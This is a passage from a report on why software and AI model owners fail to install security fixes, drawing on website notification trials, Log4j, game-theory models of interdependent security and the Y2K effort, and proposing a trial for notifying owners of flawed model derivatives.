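The nameserver result has two figures, one for each version of the email the team tested. Both are too high because the team left out the contacts it could not reach but kept everyone in the control group. If the unreachable contacts fixed their servers at the control group's rate of 5 percent, the rates for everyone the team tried to reach would be about 9 and 10 percent.

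Neglect may explain the small effect on WordPress sites. WordPress has updated itself by default since 2013, so Stock and colleagues suspect that many sites still running an old version were no longer maintained. Conditions were much better in the Google Analytics trial, where owners could fix the problem by changing a setting and faced legal liability if they didn't. The researchers had also left out sites with no published contact details.

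Results elsewhere have mostly been modest. In *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale* (2019), Zeng, Li and colleagues tested notices about four faults in websites' encryption settings on groups of 1,000 sites, which they followed for 56 days. For some of the faults, notices made a repair 25 to 56 percent more likely. But few sites fixed these faults without a notice, so the notices led to extra repairs at only about 10 percent of sites in each group.

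*Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual fix rate for website flaws after a notice at 20 to 30 percent, including owners who would have acted anyway. The lowest fix rate in the review by Chen and van der Ham-de Vos is 2.25 percent, from a 2024 effort that told operators about 15,046 badly configured servers for internet-connected devices.

### Most messages never reach anyone who can act

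In an earlier trial, *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues divided about 44,800 vulnerable websites into five equal groups. They left one group alone and tried a different route for each of the others: standard addresses such as webmaster@, the address in the domain's WHOIS record, the hosting company, and national security teams and similar bodies. They sent reports about 35,832 websites, but recipients read only 2,064 of the reports, or 5.8 percent. About 40 percent of the sites in those 2,064 reports were then fixed, so reading a report can explain repairs at only about 2.3 percent of the notified sites.

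The 2018 trial shows where people dropped out. In one group of emails, Stock and colleagues included a logo that loaded from their own server, so they could tell when someone opened the message. The emails named the problem and linked to a full report.

| Stage | Exposed source code | Outdated WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Sites emailed | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Someone opened the email | 490 | 642 |
| Someone then viewed the report | 129 | 96 |
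| The site then fixed the fault | 96 | 32 |

Some mail programs block images, so more people may have opened the emails than the table shows. Even so, the biggest drop in numbers came before owners read the report. Among sites with exposed source code, three-quarters of those whose owners viewed the report fixed the problem. Of those whose owners opened the email but never viewed the report, 24 percent fixed it, compared with 13 percent of the control group, so the email alone may have been enough for some.

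Many addresses did not work. In the first round, 85 percent of emails to security@ addresses bounced, as did 62 percent of those to info@. Spam filters probably stopped many others. In the exposed-code group, someone opened the email at 10 percent of the sites that used Google for their mail, compared with at 37 percent of those that used neither Google nor Microsoft. In the nameserver trial, 56 percent of the 5,051 emails bounced.

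Better addresses help a great deal, but collecting them takes time. German law requires almost all websites to publish contact details. Three of the researchers working with Maass independently looked up these details for each site, which took about 75 seconds per site on average.

In online advertising, websites and advertising networks often list a contact address in a standard file that software can read. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2024), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, emailed websites, networks and advertisers about a type of fraud that disguises where an advert will appear. Recipients opened 79.5 percent of the emails, and the researchers think the contact files were the reason. Only 14 percent of those who opened the email replied, and more than two-thirds of the replies looked like standard templates.

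### Whom to write to

When the owner is hard to find, the sender can ask somebody else to pass the message on. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) compared three routes in *You've Got Vulnerability*. They wrote directly to the network's WHOIS contact, wrote to the country's national computer emergency response team (CERT), or asked the American team, US-CERT, to inform the other national teams. They reported three kinds of fault: industrial control systems open to the internet, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic.

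Direct messages worked best for the first two problems. Two days after the firewall notices went out, 9.8 percent of contacts who had received a detailed direct email had fixed something, compared with 3.1 percent when the notice went to a national CERT and 1.4 percent when it went to US-CERT. After two weeks, notifying US-CERT had worked no better than sending nothing, and one national team said it had never heard from US-CERT. No route made a significant difference for the flooding servers. Network operators had already received several rounds of warnings about them.

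The firewall part of the trial had no true control group because the team wanted to warn everyone before another paper revealed the problem. Instead, the team compared the contacts' behaviour after the notices with their behaviour in the 25 days before. The industrial systems part did have a control group, and detailed direct emails there tripled the share of contacts that fixed something within two weeks. Even with the best method, at most 18 percent of contacts acted, and most of those fixed only some of their machines.

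National teams do seem to have helped in another case. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes three campaigns about open nameservers, the same fault that Çetin and colleagues had studied. In one of them, the researchers wrote to 168 national teams and linked to a page where each could compare its country's progress with others'. By the end of the three campaigns, owners had fixed 98 percent of the vulnerable domains and 54 percent of the vulnerable nameservers. But the researchers had notified every national team with vulnerable servers in its area, so they had no unnotified group for comparison. Some teams were also much more effective than others, as Li and colleagues had found.

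The 2017 nameserver trial shows why reachability matters when choosing whom to notify. Emails in its first campaign went to the nameservers' operators, and those in a later one went to the networks that hosted the servers. After 13 days, about 12 percent of the operators who received an email had fixed the fault, compared with about 7 percent when the network received it. But the emails reached only 40 percent of the operators, while 91 percent of those sent to networks arrived. Every 100 attempts therefore led to about five repairs when the emails went to operators and about six when they went to networks. The comparison is rough because the two campaigns covered different servers, but it does not favour emailing operators directly.

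An intermediary with a close relationship to the owner can do better. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with an internet provider that knew which customers had vulnerable equipment. According to the review by Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 75 percent of the customers the provider emailed fixed the problem, as did 87 percent of those whose connection it restricted until they acted.

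Hosting companies are also easy to contact, and most of the 24 hosting firms and web agencies that Stivala and colleagues interviewed said they handled security notices routinely. But they generally regarded flaws in a website's own software as the customer's problem, so a notice can reach the right department and go no further.

### What the message should say

Messages seem to work better when they include everything the owner needs. Li and colleagues found that detailed emails got about 55 percent more contacts to act within two days than brief ones, though the gap narrowed later and was not statistically significant. Only about 17 percent of those sent a link to more information followed it. In the 2018 website trial, the least effective email about exposed code was a friendly note that said only that there was a security problem and asked whom to tell.

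A tool that let owners see the flaw for themselves made no clear difference to whether they fixed it. Çetin and colleagues gave half of their recipients a link to a website that could add a harmless record to the owner's own nameserver, proving that a stranger could change it. In the first campaign, only 12 percent visited. Almost 60 percent of the visitors fixed the fault within 19 days, compared with around 10 percent of the others, but the visitors were probably more interested to begin with. Among everyone who could be reached, the group with the link did not do significantly better than the group without it. Nearly half of the attempts to use the tool failed, because people entered names that were not on their vulnerable server.

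Trials of translated messages have had mixed results. Li and colleagues found that German and Dutch recipients acted less often on messages in their own language than on English ones. Some suspected fraud when an American university wrote to them in their own language. Zeng and colleagues sent messages through Google in 39 languages and found no difference between translated and English messages, perhaps because recipients expected Google to write in their language.

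It is also unclear how much the sender matters. Maass and colleagues got 76 percent of owners to act by sending letters from a university law group that presented the problem as a breach of the law. They got 34 percent to act by sending emails from computer scientists that presented it as a privacy problem. The messages differed in sender, medium and argument, so the gap does not show the effect of any one of them. The law group's reminder letters also all mentioned fines by mistake, even when the first letter to that owner had not.

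Other trials suggest that the sender's identity matters less. Stock and colleagues added a digital signature to prove who had sent an email, and it did not help. Vekaria and colleagues found that notices from academics and from a well-known activist group worked about equally well, except that websites responded more to the activists. In the survey by Zeng and colleagues, owners rated Google's messages as more trustworthy than a university's, but repairs did not differ significantly among sites that both could reach.

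The Google messages went through Search Console, a free service that website owners sign up for. Owners who had signed up were more likely to fix some faults whether or not anyone wrote to them, so an opt-in channel can look more effective than it is. Search Console's reach was also limited, since only 4 to 11 percent of the sites with each fault were registered.

One reminder may be worth sending. In the 2018 trial, the effect on exposed code rose from 7 to 11 percentage points after a reminder sent at two weeks, while a second reminder added nothing. Li and colleagues waited a month before writing again and saw no effect.

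### Contacting the owner of a model

None of these trials involved AI models, nor did any of the 15 disclosure and notification efforts that Chen and van der Ham-de Vos reviewed. How often model owners would respond to a notice is therefore unknown, but the website trials give some idea of which channels to try.

On Hugging Face, a model's page can have a public discussion board. Anyone with an account can use it to describe a problem or propose a change to the model's files, and the owner can accept or reject the change. A proposed change could add a safety adapter and instructions for using it, which would save the owner some work. The board is attached to the model, so nobody has to guess an email address. But an owner can switch the board off, ignore its notifications or abandon the account.

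The original model's developer can post a notice on the model's card without anyone's help, but it mostly reaches people who come back to that page. A company whose software downloads the model automatically may never see it, and neither will someone who got a derivative from another page. Organisations often link to their own website, which may list a security contact, but an individual may have given only a username.

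It is also unclear how many derivatives still have someone looking after them. The hub shows when the files last changed, but this is only a rough indication. Among the WordPress sites whose report someone had viewed, those that fixed the fault had last updated their content 60 days earlier on average, compared with 115 days for those that did not. This measure would be less reliable for models, because a model can work well for years without changes to its files.

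Looking up contacts by hand is feasible for the most popular models. At 75 seconds per model, one person could in around 60 hours go through the 2,875 models that receive about half of Hugging Face's downloads. The groups that convert other developers' models into more efficient formats should be near the top of the contact list.

Notifying a derivative's publisher does not notify the people who have already downloaded it, such as a clinic running a medical model that a stranger posted last year. The developer of a gated model may have email addresses for people who downloaded the original and can write to them directly. For everyone else, the best option may be to ask each publisher to post the notice on the derivative's page.

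### A trial that would settle the question

An upstream developer with a tested fix could run a trial much like the Heartbleed one. The developer would list the public derivatives of the flawed model and randomly divide their owners into four groups. One group would receive a public discussion post, another a change request containing the fix, and a third an email to an address found by hand. The fourth would receive a direct message only after four weeks. All four groups could see the notice on the original model's card, so the trial would measure what a direct message adds to that notice.

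The developer should assign owners, rather than individual models, to groups, since one person may own dozens of models. Owners who build on each other's models should also be in the same group, or a notice to one could reach another in the control group. Vekaria and colleagues had this problem with advertising companies, which deal with each other constantly. They could not separate the websites, networks and advertisers into independent groups, so they wrote to each type in turn, several weeks apart.

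If 10 percent of owners would fix their models without a message and 15 percent would with one, the trial would need about 700 owners in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Only the largest model families are likely to have the 2,800 owners needed for four groups. The developer of a smaller family could compare one kind of message with no message, or several developers could pool their results.

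A model should count as fixed only if its published files pass the developer's test for the flaw, because an owner can accept a change request without checking that it works. Testers should not know which group a model belongs to. The results should include every owner assigned to a group, even those whose email bounced. They should also give separate shares for owners, models and downloads, since repairing one popular derivative may protect more people than repairing a hundred obscure ones.

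Private copies need a different measure. The developer could send each person on a gated model's download list a personal link to the fix and count how many links were used. This would show who had downloaded the fix, but not who had installed it.

Withholding a notice from the control group is hard to justify if the flaw could cause serious harm in the meantime. The Heartbleed researchers delayed their second wave of notices by only nine days, and the flaw was already public. A model developer could use a similarly short delay, or run the trial first on a less dangerous flaw, such as a faulty prompt template, and apply what it learns to more serious flaws later.

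## Why owners who know of a fix do not install it

An owner may not install a fix even after being notified of it. In the 2018 website trial, someone viewed the report for 96 outdated WordPress sites, and 64 of them stayed out of date. The owner may think the fix costs too much, have nobody with time to install it, or not want it, or the harm from leaving it out may fall on other people. Each reason calls for a different response. Free engineering help, for instance, won't persuade an owner who dislikes what the fix does.

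### What the Log4j upgrades cost

An owner who kept up with every Log4j fix in December 2021 had to upgrade four times in 18 days. The dates below for each flaw come from the Cyber Safety Review Board, and the severity scores run from 0 to 10.

| Version | Date | What it corrected | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10 December | Text in a log message could make Log4j load and run an attacker's code | 10.0 |
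| 2.16.0 | 14 December | The first repair was incomplete in some unusual configurations | 3.7, later 9.0 |
| 2.17.0 | 18 December | A lookup that referred to itself could make Log4j repeat endlessly and stop the program | 7.5 |
| 2.17.1 | 28 December | Someone able to edit the logging configuration could make Log4j run code | 6.6 |

The second Log4j upgrade was the hardest to judge. Apache at first described the remaining flaw as a way to make a program stop working, so an owner who had just installed 2.15.0 might reasonably have waited. Apache later reclassified it as a flaw that let attackers run code, and Bitnami's *Security Notices* record that its severity score rose from 3.7 to 9.0. Skipping 2.17.1 was much less risky because an attacker first needed permission to change the logging configuration, but by then owners had good reason to distrust a low score.

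Every release also restarted the chain of updates from library to framework to finished product. The hospital that had bought a booking application had to wait for the vendor again before it could install 2.17.1, perhaps while still testing the vendor's previous update. Owners with older systems had more to keep track of, because Apache issued the last repair as three versions for different generations of Java. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that the extra flaws caused confusion and "patching fatigue".

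One US cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4j, or about a year of full-time work for 16 people. The Board does not name the department or say how many systems it had, so the hours per system can't be calculated. The Board found that work on Log4j, which often lasted weeks or months, delayed other important jobs, including repairs to other flaws, and contributed to burnout among security staff.

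Owners who could not upgrade used stopgaps. Some blocked outgoing connections so a vulnerable server could not fetch an attacker's code. Others deleted JndiLookup.class, the file that contained the faulty feature, or altered the running program. Many set up firewalls to reject messages that looked like attacks, although people were soon sharing ways to disguise those messages. A few owners disconnected affected machines altogether. The Board found these measures helpful in the short term, but they did not correct the underlying fault and later guidance replaced some of them, so owners who had used them often had to do the work twice.

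Repeated fixes would be even more work for the owner of a fine-tuned model, who has to rerun all its safety and performance tests after each patch. Apache had little choice but to release Log4j 2.15.0 quickly because attacks had begun, but the developer of a model that gives bad medical advice can usually recommend a temporary filter and take longer to repair the model.

### How one owner's effort affects the others

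An owner weighs the cost of a fix against its own losses, which may be a small part of the total harm. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models owners who depend on the same system and separately decide how much effort to put into keeping it working. Each owner tries to maximise:

P × v − c × x

Here P is the chance that the system works, v is what a working system is worth to that owner, c is the cost of a unit of effort and x is the amount of effort the owner makes. P depends on everyone's effort, and Varian considers three ways in which their efforts might combine:

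- **Total effort:** P depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when people build up a single city wall.
- **Weakest link:** P depends on whoever does least, because attackers climb the lowest part of the wall.
- **Best shot:** P depends on whoever does most, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

Suppose a bank acting alone would work until the system was 90 percent reliable, while a shop with less to lose would stop at 75 percent. If reliability depends on the owners' combined effort (total effort) or on the greatest effort any one of them makes (best shot), the bank does all the work and the system is 90 percent reliable. The shop free rides, benefiting without contributing. If reliability depends on the least effort any owner makes (weakest link), it can't exceed 75 percent, because the bank gains nothing by doing more than the shop. It may be much lower, since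 neither has a reason to do more than it expects from the other.

Varian shows that when owners' costs vary, adding owners makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply. But it makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include someone for whom the work is very expensive.

Writing a fix resembles a best-shot problem because one good patch can serve everyone, so most users of a free library have little reason to help pay for it. Installing the fix can be closer to a total-effort or weakest-link problem, depending on the flaw. If a flawed model gives bad medical advice, every repaired copy prevents some harm. If the flaw lets people get instructions for a weapon, one unrepaired public copy may be enough for anyone who wants them.

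Varian finds that owners in a weakest-link system reach the best outcome available to them if one owner acts first and the others can see it. Legal penalties can also help, but in such a system they should fall only on owners who took less care than a set standard.

### When each owner waits for the others

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies owners who can harm one another by neglecting a risk. In its main example, an airline that screens its own passengers' bags may still load a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. *Game Theory and Interdependencies*, by Heal and Kunreuther, cites the destruction of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. The bag with the bomb started in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London, where staff did not inspect it because they assumed someone in Malta had.

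The same reasoning applies to two companies, A and B, with connected systems that share a flaw. Suppose that a company without the fix has a 20 percent chance of a direct attack (p = 0.2), that a successful attack costs it 100 (L = 100), and that the fix costs 15 (c = 15). An unfixed company also has a 50 percent chance of passing an attack on to the other (q = 0.5). The fix prevents direct attacks but not those that come through the other company, and each company can suffer the loss only once. These are A's expected costs:

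| | B has fixed | B has not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A fixes | 15 | 15 + 50 = 65 |
| A does not fix | 20 | 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 |

The 0.8 in the last cell is the chance that A has not already suffered a direct attack.

If B has fixed its system, A's fix saves pL = 20, which is more than the 15 it costs. If B has not, A's fix saves only p(1 − q)L = 10, because half the time the harm would reach A through B anyway. Each company therefore does better by copying the other. "Both fix" and "neither fixes" are both stable, since neither company gains by changing its decision alone, but each company loses 15 if both fix and 60 if neither does.

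A subsidy of just over 5 to one company, A, would lead both companies to fix their systems. It would bring A's cost below 10, so A would fix its system whatever B did. B would then avoid an expected loss of 20 by paying the full 15 for its own fix. A penalty of more than 5 for leaving a system unfixed would also work, as would separating the systems enough to bring q below 0.25. A might go first without help if it trusted B to follow, because its expected cost would be 15 instead of 60.

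In a larger group, one owner's fix may achieve very little at first. If each unfixed neighbour independently has a 50 percent chance of passing on an attack, a fix saves its owner 20 × 0.5ᵐ, where m is the number of unfixed neighbours. That is 5 with two such neighbours and 2.5 with three. If there were ten owners and the fix cost 4, nobody would go first. But if a campaign persuaded seven of them, the other three would each have only two unfixed neighbours. The fix would then save each of them 5, so they would install it without further persuasion.

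*Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest group of owners able to bring in everyone else is also the cheapest to win over. Its example assumes identical owners, but real owners differ, and a single supplier connected to hundreds of customers might be enough to bring in the rest. A campaign could start with owners like that.

Persuading other owners to go first only works if owners themselves stand to lose. If A bore only 10 of the loss of 100 and strangers bore the rest, its fix would save it at most 2, so it would not spend 15 on the fix even if every other owner had installed it. Y2K fits the original game, where owners bear the loss, fairly well because companies relied on one another's systems. The owner of a model that helps people cause harm is closer to the second version, where most of the loss falls on strangers. Seeing other owners go first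 would not give that owner a reason to install the fix, but a payment or legal liability could.

### Too few people to do the work

Some owners would gain from a fix and could afford it, but have nobody to install it. Others are waiting for a maintainer who is short of time. Log4j's volunteer maintainers didn't have the resources for a focused security review. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that such a review, by someone with the right security experience, could have caught the dangerous feature in 2013.

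Funding for open-source security has tended to follow disasters. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which large technology companies paid for work on OpenSSL and other neglected projects. Seven years later, Log4j still depended on volunteers. By July 2022, after Log4Shell, technology companies had pledged $150 million over two years for open-source security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That money can help maintainers write safer code and fix it faster, but a hospital still needs someone to install the fixes.

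AI has since made the shortage of maintainers more obvious by finding flaws much faster than people can fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets security researchers search software for flaws with its most capable models. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, so only about 4 percent of the reported flaws had been marked fixed.

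Another Anthropic count gives a higher fix rate. On its dashboard for the same date, 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects and 629 patched, or about 12 percent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report. Only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger, barely more than the 202 that Garrity (2026) counted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

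Even by the dashboard's count, maintainers are falling behind. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. The share with a patch has since doubled, but the number without one has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500. These figures all count patches released upstream, and Anthropic notes that owners may not have widely installed them.

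Human review also limits how quickly reports go out. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle and recommends the service only to those that are keeping up.

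Unreviewed reports leave the maintainer to work out which flaws are real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the curl project published 34 of them. Of those 34, the project had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet decided on nine. Curl is only one project, and in Anthropic's main review process, outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they checked, although that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

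Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public, because of what the project calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Keeping a flaw secret takes work, which curl now reserves for serious flaws. But severity labels are unreliable for sorting the reports. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

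More careful reports may help. Cornelißen's own project checked each of 120 AI-found flaws and sent maintainers a reproducible demonstration of each, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the flaws. But this covered only 15 projects, and having to check every flaw limits how many can be reported.

AI can also write patches, but they need checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place. The researchers began work in May 2026 and chose difficult cases, so newer models may do better and simpler flaws may be easier to repair.

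Many owners of model derivatives are probably as short of time as these volunteers. A hobbyist who has posted 40 derivatives and needs two hours to patch and test each one faces 80 hours of unpaid work. The upstream developer could do much of this work by patching and testing the public files and offering the owner the replacements.

### Which fixes deserve a campaign

Owners can't give every fix the attention they gave Log4j. By early November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 software flaws published that year. It credited Anthropic with finding 442 of them and knew of attacks using two of those. If owners had mounted an emergency response to all 442, they would have done so for 440 flaws with no known attacks.

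The true share may be higher, because VulnCheck can count only attacks that somebody has detected, and attackers may yet use some of the newer flaws. A low share also shows little about the damage one flaw can do. The Cyber Safety Review Board was surprised that attackers had exploited even Log4j less than many experts predicted. But it found no authoritative record of attacks, and the huge effort to repair systems may have prevented some.

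A campaign makes most sense when a flaw is easy to exploit and present in many important systems, or when attacks have already begun. Owners can deal with most other flaws through routine updates. The Log4j flaw clearly justified a campaign. On 10 December 2021, the day Apache released the first fix, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of those known to be under attack.

Model developers could collect minor corrections into occasional releases so that owners have fewer updates to test. But if a flaw could help someone make a weapon, developers should release the fix without waiting for a known attack, because the first misuse might be catastrophic.

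### Owners who do not want the fix

The missing length check that caused Heartbleed did nothing useful for a website, so installing the repair took the owner only time and perhaps risked some disruption. Software fixes do sometimes remove a feature. For example, Log4j 2.16.0 dropped support for lookups in log messages, and programs that relied on them had to do without. Even so, the Log4j vulnerability, which let strangers run code on an owner's machines, gave the owner no benefit.

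People use some derivatives for the behaviour that a safety fix removes. Some of these users want help causing harm. Others, such as a novelist whose old model would not write violent scenes or a security tester who needs working attack code, have legitimate reasons. A patch that restored refusals would make the model worse for all of them.

Other owners don't object to safer behaviour but would lose performance, since patches can make a model refuse harmless requests. In the two-company game, suppose installation accounts for 3 of the 15 and lost performance for 12. Free installation would still leave a cost of 12, more than the 10 that A would save while B remained unfixed. The developer would need to offer a patch that reduced performance less.

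Fix rates for ordinary software therefore probably overstate how many owners would install a fix that restores a model's refusals. In the Heartbleed trial, 57 percent of contacts eventually patched at least one machine, and presumably almost none of the others wanted to keep the flaw. If 20 percent of a model's owners rejected a safety fix and the rest behaved like the Heartbleed contacts, about 46 percent of all owners would install it (0.8 × 57). Reminders might reach more of the willing owners but would do little to persuade those who rejected the fix.

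Unwilling owners matter most when a single unsafe copy can cause the harm. In Varian's weakest-link case, reliability depends on the owner who gains least relative to the cost of acting. An owner who values the unsafe behaviour would lose by removing it, so a voluntary campaign cannot secure every copy. The campaign can still protect people who use the repaired models from bad advice, or from outsiders who manipulate an application.

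Developers can avoid some refusals by releasing security repairs separately from changes that restore a model's safeguards. If one update does both, the maker of a model with weakened safeguards may reject it and leave the computer that runs the model exposed. A developer who hides a safety fix inside a broad update to keep attackers from studying the fix runs the same risk.

Before starting a campaign, a developer can also look for owners who are unlikely to agree. Many makers of models without safeguards say so in the model's name or on its card. The developer can offer them the security repair alone and spend the time saved on the owners of medical or customer-service models, who are more likely to want the whole fix.

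## Setting deadlines, reporting and legal duties

Governments can press reluctant or overstretched owners by setting deadlines, publishing the owners' progress and attaching legal consequences to delay. The Y2K effort used all three on a huge scale. It also had a deadline nobody could postpone, which no later campaign has had.

### Two ways to repair a date

Date expansion, one of the two main ways owners could repair a two-digit year, changed every stored "98" to "1998", along with every program that read it. NCUA (1998), the US regulator of credit unions, called it a true fix but the slowest and most expensive one, because it included historical records.

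Windowing kept two-digit years and added a rule for reading them. With a pivot of 50, a program reads numbers above 50 as years in the 1900s and the rest as years in the 2000s, so it correctly treats a loan from "98" to "05" as lasting seven years. Windowing was the most common repair, according to EBSCO's reference article *Y2K "Crisis"*. But the rule covers only 100 years, so a pension system with a pivot of 50 would read a birth year of 1947, stored as "47", as 2047.

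Either repair could disrupt exchanges with other organisations. Expansion makes each record two characters longer. If a bank sends "2005" to a partner whose program uses two-digit years, the program may read the extra digits as the start of the next item, such as the amount owed. Windowing keeps the length the same, but the partners may choose different pivots. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned about this in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

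| Year sent | Read with a pivot of 50 | Read with a pivot of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1984 | 1984 |
| 05 | 2005 | 2005 |
| 40 | 2040 | 1940 |

Two partners with these pivots might exchange records for months before one of them sent a mortgage ending in 2040.

Partners therefore had to agree on a format and a date for switching to it. If they could not switch together, one could build a bridge, a program that converts two-digit years to four digits or back. A filter could catch bad dates before they reached the receiving system. Joel Willemssen, a director at GAO, told the House that federal agencies' most important systems had almost 500,000 data exchanges with other agencies, states, local governments and companies (Willemssen 1998, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*).

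In October 1997, federal and state officials meeting in Pennsylvania agreed to use four-digit years in their data exchanges. Nextgov's *Agencies tackle nuts and bolts of Year 2000 problem* (1998) reported that agencies then had to tell states about their exchanges by 1 February 1998 and agree on formats and conversion dates by 1 March. The Social Security Administration, which had started its Y2K work in 1989, built an automated system to track when each agreement was due. But in the first quarter of 1998, about half of agencies had not finished assessing their exchanges, and almost half had reached agreement on 10 percent of them or fewer.

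The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, avoided these negotiations because it controlled the software its partners used to exchange data with it. It could change the format for everyone, much as OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o.

Some partners still sent incorrect dates after the deadline. By mid-February 2000, 872 senders had submitted at least 50,475 claims to Medicare, the US health programme for older people, with treatment dates in 1900 or 2099. GAO reported that most came from healthcare providers that had not upgraded their systems. Medicare returned the claims, which gave these providers an immediate reason to repair their software.

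### From a slow start to 99.9 percent

Some organisations had ignored warnings for years. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) describes working for a bank in 1986 while it installed a new accounting package. His boss pointed out that the package used two-digit years and would start to fail in 1999. Senior managers refused to reconsider because the board had already approved the plan. The bank eventually spent a great deal of money on repairs. It had modified the package so heavily that it had to remove most of its own changes before it could install the corrected version. Owners of fine-tuned models have the same problem when a developer corrects the base model.

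The US government was slow too. A House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on Y2K in April 1996 and began grading federal agencies that year. In May 1997 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, started requiring quarterly progress reports from the 24 largest departments and agencies. The reports covered "mission-critical" systems, those an agency needed for its main work. A system was compliant if it handled dates correctly before and after the turn of the century.

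| Report | Mission-critical systems compliant |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% (1,598 of 7,649) |
| February 1998 | About 35% |
| May 1998 | 40% (2,914 of 7,336) |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

At the first year's pace, agencies would have reached only about 70 percent by the end of 1999. In early 1998, more than 3,500 systems still needed repair, and agencies planned to replace over 1,100 others. Another GAO official, Dodaro (1998), testified in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* that agencies were unlikely to finish in time and urged them to start with the systems most important to health, safety, people's finances and national security.

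Repairing the code was often the smaller part of fixing the Year 2000 problem. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for agencies, divided the work into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. An agency first had to list its systems, their owners and their connections to other systems. Many organisations had never had such a list. GAO expected testing to take more than a year and possibly over half the budget, since a repaired program could still fail when it exchanged data with another.

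Pressure on the agencies increased as 2000 approached. In 1997, OMB sorted them into three groups. Four agencies had made too little progress, 12 had made some but still worried OMB, and eight seemed on course. In 1998, OMB made the first two groups report monthly. That February, President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, and later in the year its chair and the Vice President met the heads of lagging agencies. The Department of Energy said that the House subcommittee's published grades got the attention of its senior managers.

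Congress also gave agencies $3.35 billion in emergency funds in October 1998. The government let them pay some programmers extra to stay and rehire retired staff without the usual cut in pay or pension. OMB moved the target for having repaired systems in use from November 1999 up to March 1999. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met the earlier date, but the others still had nine months before the start of 2000.

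These measures were introduced together, so the record can't show how much each contributed. The 99.9 percent figure covers only the most important systems at the largest agencies and is based mostly on the agencies' own reports.

### Owners the government could not command

Businesses had no equivalent of OMB. The President's Council set up more than 25 working groups, each covering a sector such as electricity or telecommunications, and the groups worked with over 250 outside organisations. Trade associations surveyed their members, held seminars and passed on test results. The Senate Special Committee thought this attention gave companies a reason not to finish last.

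The government could do more in finance, where it already had regulators. Through a joint council, US bank regulators gave banks until 30 June 1999 to finish testing their most important systems, and examiners checked their progress. The government also ordered stock brokerages to comply by 31 August 1999, according to EBSCO. The Securities and Exchange Commission took action against brokers that did not report on their readiness, so a firm could face action before any of its computers failed.

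A brokerage could not discover a mismatch with an exchange unless the two tested together. The industry's trade association formed a Y2K committee in 1995 and later added one for testing. In March and April 1999, hundreds of firms, exchanges and clearing organisations moved the dates on their test systems forward and traded with each other as if the year were turning to 2000.

In December 1998, the United Nations and the World Bank brought together Y2K representatives from more than 120 countries. The representatives asked for a body to link their work, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in February 1999, less than 11 months before the deadline. It sent bulletins about every ten days to over 400 contacts in more than 170 countries and supported 45 regional conferences. Countries that started late could learn which equipment others had already tested. The center had the backing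 of the UN and the World Bank but was never formally part of either, which let it act quickly.

Money also helped. Richer countries and international bodies gave poorer countries more than $100 million for Y2K projects, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. Multinational companies also repaired the systems in their foreign offices and pressed local suppliers to repair theirs. The Senate Special Committee later said it had underestimated the companies' influence.

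### A law that made it safer to share information

Many companies would not say whether their products were ready for Y2K. Anderson, who advised Cambridge University on its preparations, found that suppliers' letters seemed "crafted by lawyers to give no bankable assurance at all". The UK's Medical Devices Agency refused to collect manufacturers' statements centrally because it could not verify them, so hundreds of British hospitals and research institutes wrote to the same suppliers and received the same evasive replies. The US Food and Drug Administration did set up a public site listing medical equipment, which received about 317,000 inquiries in 18 months.

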